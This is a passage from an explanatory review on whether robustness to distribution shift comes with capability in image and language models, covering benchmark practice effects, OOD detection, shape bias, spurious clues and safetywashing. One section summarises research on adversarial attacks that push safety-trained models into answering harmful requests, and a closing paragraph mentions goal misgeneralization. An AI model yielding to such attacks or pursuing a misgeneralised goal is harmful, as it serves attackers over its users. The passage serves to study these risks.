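Language models can also seem to improve because their training includes tasks like those in the test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) distinguishes this from contamination, where the test questions appear in the training data. A developer might add question-and-answer examples to pretraining, or choose pretraining data by their effect on benchmark scores, which gives the model practice at the task without showing it the test answers.

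They compared 56 models trained before or after November 2023, around when developers began to report such practices. Their regression relates accuracy to pretraining compute C:

accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here r is accuracy from guessing, c is the point at which accuracy starts to rise above r, and α is the rate of that rise. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal compute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated θ before and after they fine-tuned every model on the same task-related data. The table gives θ in percentage points.

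| Benchmark | As released | After equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge, rewritten as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, rewritten as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The last two rows suggest that practice with the format is the cause. Researchers usually score ARC and HellaSwag by which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question, and newer models had no significant advantage under that scoring. They did have one when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options and asked the model to pick one. When they scored MMLU by continuation instead, the newer models' advantage nearly disappeared.

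In another experiment, they fine-tuned only the older models on task data and compared them with copies that had not been fine-tuned. The fine-tuned models led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' leads. Fine-tuning both the fine-tuned models and the copies on the same data then removed the leads.

A model with extra practice for a benchmark would score higher than the trend predicts from its loss on general text, so it could look effectively robust. The evidence that practice explains the advantage is stronger for MMLU than for GSM8K, because changing only the format removed most of the gap on MMLU. The GSM8K adjustment used about 600,000 mathematics examples, which may have taught the older models mathematics as well as the form of the test. On both benchmarks, the practice is still useful to someone who wants to use the model for that kind of task.

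Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the same adjustment to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, fine-tuning each model separately for each benchmark. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The average τ between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76. If there are no ties, two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order 88% of the time on average, up from 76%. A single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores after fine-tuning, up from 70%.

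This result appears to conflict with that of Boglioni and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. Zhang and colleagues trained each model on the benchmark's own training data, so all the tests were ID, and their rankings show which models learn new tasks well. Boglioni and colleagues trained on one dataset, tested on others and removed the effect of ID accuracy. A model can be good at learning almost any task and still perform unpredictably on data unlike its fine-tuning examples.

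### Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

After pretraining, models usually go through instruction tuning, in which developers train them on examples of instructions with good responses. Zhang and colleagues found that this weakens the link between how well a model predicts general text and how well it performs tasks. They ranked models by perplexity, a measure based on loss, on Wikipedia, StackExchange and scientific preprint texts from 2025, which were too recent to be in the pretraining data. This ranking agreed well with the ranking on benchmarks after fine-tuning for models without instruction tuning (τ = 0.78), but much less for instruction-tuned models (τ = 0.51).

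Zhang and colleagues explain that instruction tuning tends to improve benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting general text. A loss-to-loss curve fitted to pretrained models may therefore predict the instruction-tuned versions that people use poorly, and a departure from that curve is not necessarily a gain in robustness. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found similar results when they repeated their comparison on 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, so practice on test-like tasks can explain differences between those models too.

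Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes highly rated ones more likely. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on a small Qwen model trained this way on GSM8K's mathematics problems. The training slightly raised the model's average accuracy on five benchmarks of knowledge and programming, from 53.5% to 55.1% with the basic method and 56.8% with the best variant. However, another variant lowered average accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 72.6% to 67.5%, with large differences between runs.

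*On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) compares how well models in the Qwen2.5 family with three kinds of training still solve mathematics problems when the instructions add constraints. Models trained with reinforcement learning tended to keep more of their performance than models trained to imitate long written-out reasoning. The paper calls this observation preliminary, and the models came from different developers and differed in training data as well as training method.

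Neither experiment compares the models with a baseline fit. An average gain of one to three points after training on mathematics could match, exceed or fall short of what the trend predicts for a model that has improved in general. To find out, researchers would need to plot many reinforcement-learning checkpoints against models that reached the same mathematics accuracy in other ways.

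## Whether robustness comes free with capability

Capability is a loose term for how well a model performs across many tasks. The trends in image and language models suggest a simple argument that capable models need no separate work on robustness:

1. OOD accuracy follows ID accuracy.
2. More capable models have higher ID accuracy.
3. Developers train more capable models on broader data, which often adds effective robustness.
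4. Robustness will therefore improve as a by-product of capability.

The first premise has exceptions, such as the tissue slides from a new hospital, and the third holds only if the additional data cover the shift. Even on a shift where accuracy follows a perfect line, the conclusion is true only in some senses of "robustness".

### Three senses of "free"

A more capable model could have higher OOD accuracy, a smaller gap between its ID and OOD accuracy, or positive effective robustness. It can have one of these without the others. Suppose that on some invented shift every model falls exactly on this line:

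Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) = 0.7 · Φ⁻¹(acc_ID)

| ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Gap in points | OOD error rate divided by ID error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72.2% | 7.8 | 1.4 |
| 88% | 79.5% | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| 95% | 87.5% | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 94.8% | 4.2 | 5.2 |

OOD accuracy rises from row to row. The gap between ID and OOD accuracy widens until ID accuracy reaches about 88%, then narrows. Effective robustness is zero in every row because all four models are on the line.

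Meanwhile, the ratio of the out-of-distribution error rate to the ID error rate keeps growing, and would be about 15 at 99.9% ID accuracy. A model's error rate is the area in the tail of a bell curve beyond the probit of its accuracy. The shift moves that point 30% closer to the centre, which increases the tail area by a larger factor when the point starts farther out.

The 99% model is still the better choice for someone who only wants few mistakes, because it makes 52 errors per 1,000 shifted pictures, while the 80% model makes 278. The ratio of shifted errors to ID errors matters to people who plan from the ID test. If a hospital hires just enough staff to correct a 1% error rate, they will have about five times as many errors to correct after the shift.

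Lines fitted to real models show the same pattern. At ID accuracies of 80%, 95% and 99%, the CIFAR-10.1 line of Baek and colleagues gives ratios of 1.6, 2.4 and 4.1. The ImageNetV2 line of Andreassen and colleagues, which uses the logit scale, gives 1.6, 1.9 and 2.3. The ratio grows much more slowly on ImageNetV2, although the 2.3 is an extrapolation beyond the most accurate models used to fit the line.

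Moving along a line never produces effective robustness, so any effective robustness that comes with capability must have another cause, such as the broader data in the third premise. A developer who collects those data to improve general performance may get effective robustness without extra work. But different data sources helped CLIP with different shifts, so a developer worried about a particular shift may still have to find data that cover it.

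The argument also covers only accuracy on shifts that nobody designed to make the model fail. People concerned with robustness often also want a model to resist attacks or flag unfamiliar inputs.

### Adversarial inputs

Theorem 1 assumes a shift in a random direction, so it gives no reason to expect that better models will resist an attacker who chooses the shift.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested whether larger language models are harder to attack. They used Pythia models of up to about 12 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models of up to 14 billion. They fine-tuned the models to classify text, in tasks such as recognising spam or judging whether a film review was positive. They then added short strings to the text to change the model's answer. They measured how often correct answers became wrong, so mistakes a model made before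 the attack didn't make it look easier to attack.

Among models without safety training, larger size improved resistance to attack on some tasks but not others. On the film reviews, the strongest attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On the spam task, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with about 124 million. Both the smallest and the largest Pythia models classified at least 98% of ordinary messages correctly, so a developer could not have judged their resistance to attack from ID accuracy.

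Size was more useful in combination with adversarial training. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to reach a given level of resistance, although they needed more computing power. They were also often more resistant to a kind of attack they had not been trained on. Among Qwen2.5 models that had already had safety training, larger ones were consistently harder to push into answering harmful requests. Howe and colleagues suspect this is because larger models learn more from each safety training example. On this evidence, capability makes work on adversarial robustness more effective but doesn't replace it.

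Attackers still had the advantage at every model size tested. When both sides doubled their computing power, attacks succeeded more often. The advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that sufficiently large, adversarially trained models might eventually take more computing power to attack than to defend. That would require the trend to continue well beyond the model sizes in the experiment.

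### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

In their 2016 agenda, Amodei and colleagues also called for models that can detect when they are performing badly. One part of this is OOD detection, or flagging inputs that differ from the training data. The usual test for image classifiers uses pictures of things that belong to none of the classifier's classes. Any label would be wrong, so a good classifier should not give one.

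Researchers have often assumed that more accurate classifiers are better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested this assumption with 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. The networks differed in how they were trained, for example in data augmentation or training length. The paper tested each network with 21 detectors, which are methods that work on a trained network without retraining it. One simple detector uses the network's confidence in its top answer. Others measure how far a picture's features are from those of the training pictures.

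The unfamiliar pictures came from eight datasets, ranging from objects similar to ImageNet's to handwritten digits and simulated sensor failures. The main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a detector rates a random unfamiliar picture as less familiar than a random ImageNet picture. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

Detection improved with accuracy only among the less accurate networks. For networks with accuracy up to 76.2%, the level a ResNet-50 reaches with the original training procedure, the rank correlation between accuracy and detection was 0.38. Above that level it was −0.08, and over all networks 0.04. Krumpl and colleagues describe this as a rise followed by a decline, but a correlation of −0.08 is so weak that the decline is better described as no improvement. The rise may not be due to accuracy, because most of the less accurate networks were trained adversarially,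 which also narrows the differences between a network's outputs.

The detectors also varied widely around the average. As accuracy rose above the baseline, some became clearly worse, others hardly changed, and one showed no decline. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the losses partly to training techniques that blend pictures. These techniques raise accuracy but squeeze the network's features and top outputs into a narrower range, which makes familiar and unfamiliar pictures harder to separate. A developer who adopts a better training recipe may therefore need to test the detector again.

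This is good evidence that higher accuracy alone is not enough to improve detection. It is weaker evidence about capability, because Krumpl and colleagues deliberately kept the network and the dataset fixed. Earlier studies that compared many architectures had found that more accurate models were better at detection. Krumpl and colleagues regard differences in the networks' capacity as a confounder in those studies. But developers build more capable models partly by increasing capacity, so detection could still improve from one generation to the next.

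### Recognising objects by shape

People can recognise a cat from its outline alone. A study led by Biyu He, published in *iScience* in September 2026, compared how well people and more than 200 neural networks of varied design and training recognise objects in this way. According to *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), a report in the Swiss newspaper Südostschweiz, He's team altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur, or filled the picture with many small copies of an object, which kept the details but removed the overall outline.

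No network reproduced the human pattern across all conditions, and every network did worse than people when only the silhouette was available. This doesn't rule out robustness improving with capability, since more accurate networks could have come closer to people while still doing worse. Silhouettes are also rare among photographs, so some networks may have failed because they saw too few in training, just as models trained without drawings fail on sketches.

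*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* describes a similar gap in a smaller comparison. It used pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. When the pictures lacked shading and other signs of depth, five leading networks classified them by shape in 35% of trials and by texture in 27%. People told to classify by shape were right 87% of the time, and people told to classify by texture were right 56% of the time.

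The networks had no such instructions, which makes the comparison uneven. But their answers matched either the shape or the texture in only about 61% of trials, and in many of the others they recognised neither, so their preference for texture can't be the whole reason they fell short of 87%.

Researchers disagree about how to describe this weakness. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) argues that leading vision networks achieve high ImageNet accuracy by using local shortcuts, which makes them brittle. It recommends architectures and training methods that combine texture with overall shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) uses controlled experiments that suppress particular features to reject the usual claim of a texture bias. Pictures with conflicting shape and texture test which one a network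 favors, while suppressing a feature tests how much the network relies on it, so the two methods can give different results for the same network.

Shape recognition is relevant here only if it makes models more robust. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) provides some evidence that it does. It tested people and networks on objects drawn as separate line fragments, and reports that the ability to join fragments into a contour is associated with better object recognition and more robustness to altered images. Training data may also affect shape recognition. In the feature-suppression experiments, models trained on images with text behaved most like humans, and models trained on medical or satellite images relied on different features than models trained on ordinary photographs did.

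### Misleading clues in multimodal models

The optimistic argument should apply best to multimodal models that answer questions about pictures, because they are general-purpose and trained on very broad data. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models still rely on spurious correlations. For example, a model might answer that the weather is rainy because someone is holding an umbrella, even though the picture shows bright sun.

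They built their benchmark, SpuriVerse, from the mistakes of one model, GPT-4o:

1. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks and got 11,225 of them wrong.
2. GPT-4o then identified 1,717 of these errors as possible results of a spurious correlation, and human reviewers accepted 194.
3. For each accepted error, an image generator made ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without it. The correct answer was the same for all of them.
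4. Yang and colleagues kept the 124 cases in which the misleading feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

The table gives accuracy in percent for seven of the 15 models, in order of their accuracy on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks.

| Model | Ordinary questions | Original misleading pictures | Generated misleading pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
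| o3 | 85.5 | 29.0 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 15.3 | 47.0 |
| o4-mini | 82.0 | 33.1 | 51.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.8 | 27.4 | 37.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 77.6 | 37.9 | 42.4 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 73.1 | 37.9 | 42.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 64.0 | 21.0 | 24.6 |
| Random guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

All 15 models scored below chance on the original pictures. A model that only lacked information should score close to chance, so these scores suggest that the misleading feature draws models towards a particular wrong answer. But the original pictures were all ones GPT-4o had got wrong, so they exaggerate that model's weakness and probably that of similar models. ImageNet-A has the same problem.

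The generated pictures reduce this bias because they are new to every model, although the last selection step still favoured pictures that at least one of the three models used there got wrong. They also give some support to the optimistic argument. Across the 15 models, those that were more accurate on ordinary questions also tended to be more accurate on the generated misleading pictures, with a correlation of about 0.8, compared with only about 0.2 for the original misleading pictures. But even o4-mini was only about 11 points above guessing on the generated ones. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show how well the leading models of late 2026 would do.

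Warning GPT-4o about misleading features and asking it to describe them before answering raised its accuracy on the original pictures from 16.1% to 41.9%. Its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by only about two points. Asking it to reason step by step without the warning raised accuracy on the original pictures to 25.0%. GPT-4o could evidently extract the information needed to answer some of the questions it had got wrong.

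Fine-tuning had a larger effect. Yang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on generated pictures for some of the spurious correlations and tested it on the original pictures for others. Accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, which suggests that the model had learned something general about misleading clues. But its performance on ordinary questions fell by about 14%. They interpret this drop as a sign that some of models' usual accuracy comes from shortcuts. The model may also have simply learned to avoid the obvious answer, which helps on SpuriVerse but hurts on most questions. The test covered only about 25 correlations, too few to show how far the improvement extends.

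OODBench tested ten models, all released after CLIP, on roughly 40,000 yes-or-no questions about common objects. It found lower accuracy on background objects and unusual forms, which suggests that models can struggle with familiar categories too. Lin and colleagues argue that training mostly teaches a model to connect text with the main objects in a picture, so it learns less about the background. If so, adding more web pictures may help less than adding captions that describe the whole scene. As with SpuriVerse, though, the way the pictures were selected may exaggerate the problem.

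Such clues can matter more in medicine. Yang and colleagues give the example of pneumonia detectors that may rely on metal tokens in an X-ray instead of signs of disease. The chest tubes described earlier are a similar shortcut.

### Is separate research still needed?

On a data-centred view, models fail under shift mostly because of what their training data lack. Fang and colleagues' experiments on CLIP are the best-known evidence for this view. The SpuriVerse results also fit it, since fine-tuning on examples of misleading clues improved accuracy on clues the model had not trained on. People who hold this view can expect many failures to disappear as developers collect more data. But to make the SpuriVerse examples, researchers had to find the failures first and then create pictures that targeted them. That is robustness work separate from ordinary data collection, even if the remedy is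 data.

Other researchers doubt that the average trend is a safe guide because it can hide the reversals that Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found in some groups of examples. If one of these groups is patients with a particular condition, choosing the most accurate model could harm them, regardless of its effect on average accuracy. This is a reason to test important groups separately, but it doesn't show that capability usually reduces robustness.

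In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) conclude that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that do not shrink as models become more capable, because developers will make progress on the others anyway. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting improvements in capability as advances in safety. They give robustness to distribution shift as an example of research on present flaws, and warn that researchers who choose topics by looking for such flaws may end up working on something too close to general capability.

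They propose a test for any safety benchmark:

1. Collect many models' scores on a range of capability benchmarks. For language models, they used 12 benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K.
2. Put the benchmarks on a common scale and find the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most. This is each model's capability score. Among 26 chat models, it accounted for about 71% of the variation in benchmark results.
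3. Calculate the rank correlation between the capability score and the score on the safety benchmark.

A high correlation means that the benchmark probably measures capability. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, which measure how well chat models satisfy human preferences, had correlations of 0.79 and 0.62. The average correlation between two capability benchmarks was 0.68, and Ren and colleagues regard anything below 0.4 as low. With at most 26 models, these values are imprecise. A measured correlation of 0.62 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.8, so a benchmark with a mid-range correlation could easily fall on the wrong side of a threshold.

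For vision models, Ren and colleagues use ImageNet accuracy as the capability score. By that standard, accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost entirely measures capability, so a researcher who reports a gain on it should correct for ImageNet accuracy, as the effective robustness metric does.

But a high rank correlation is not a good reason to stop working on a problem, because it does not measure how many errors remain. On the invented line with slope 0.7, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy is exactly 1, yet the best model makes five times as many errors after the shift. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm an error does, which a correlation does not measure either. Accuracy results also do not show which goals a model pursues under shift, so they cannot rule out goal misgeneralization. Ren and colleagues, quoting earlier work, use this term for cases where a system's abilities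 carry over to a new situation but its goal does not.

A correlation also describes only the models used to compute it. Before CLIP, nearly every ImageNet classifier followed the same trend on ImageNetV2, so a researcher could have concluded that only more capability would help. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNetV2 was then well above the trend. A high correlation among existing models can mean that only capability affects a problem, or that nobody has yet tried training data that also affects it.
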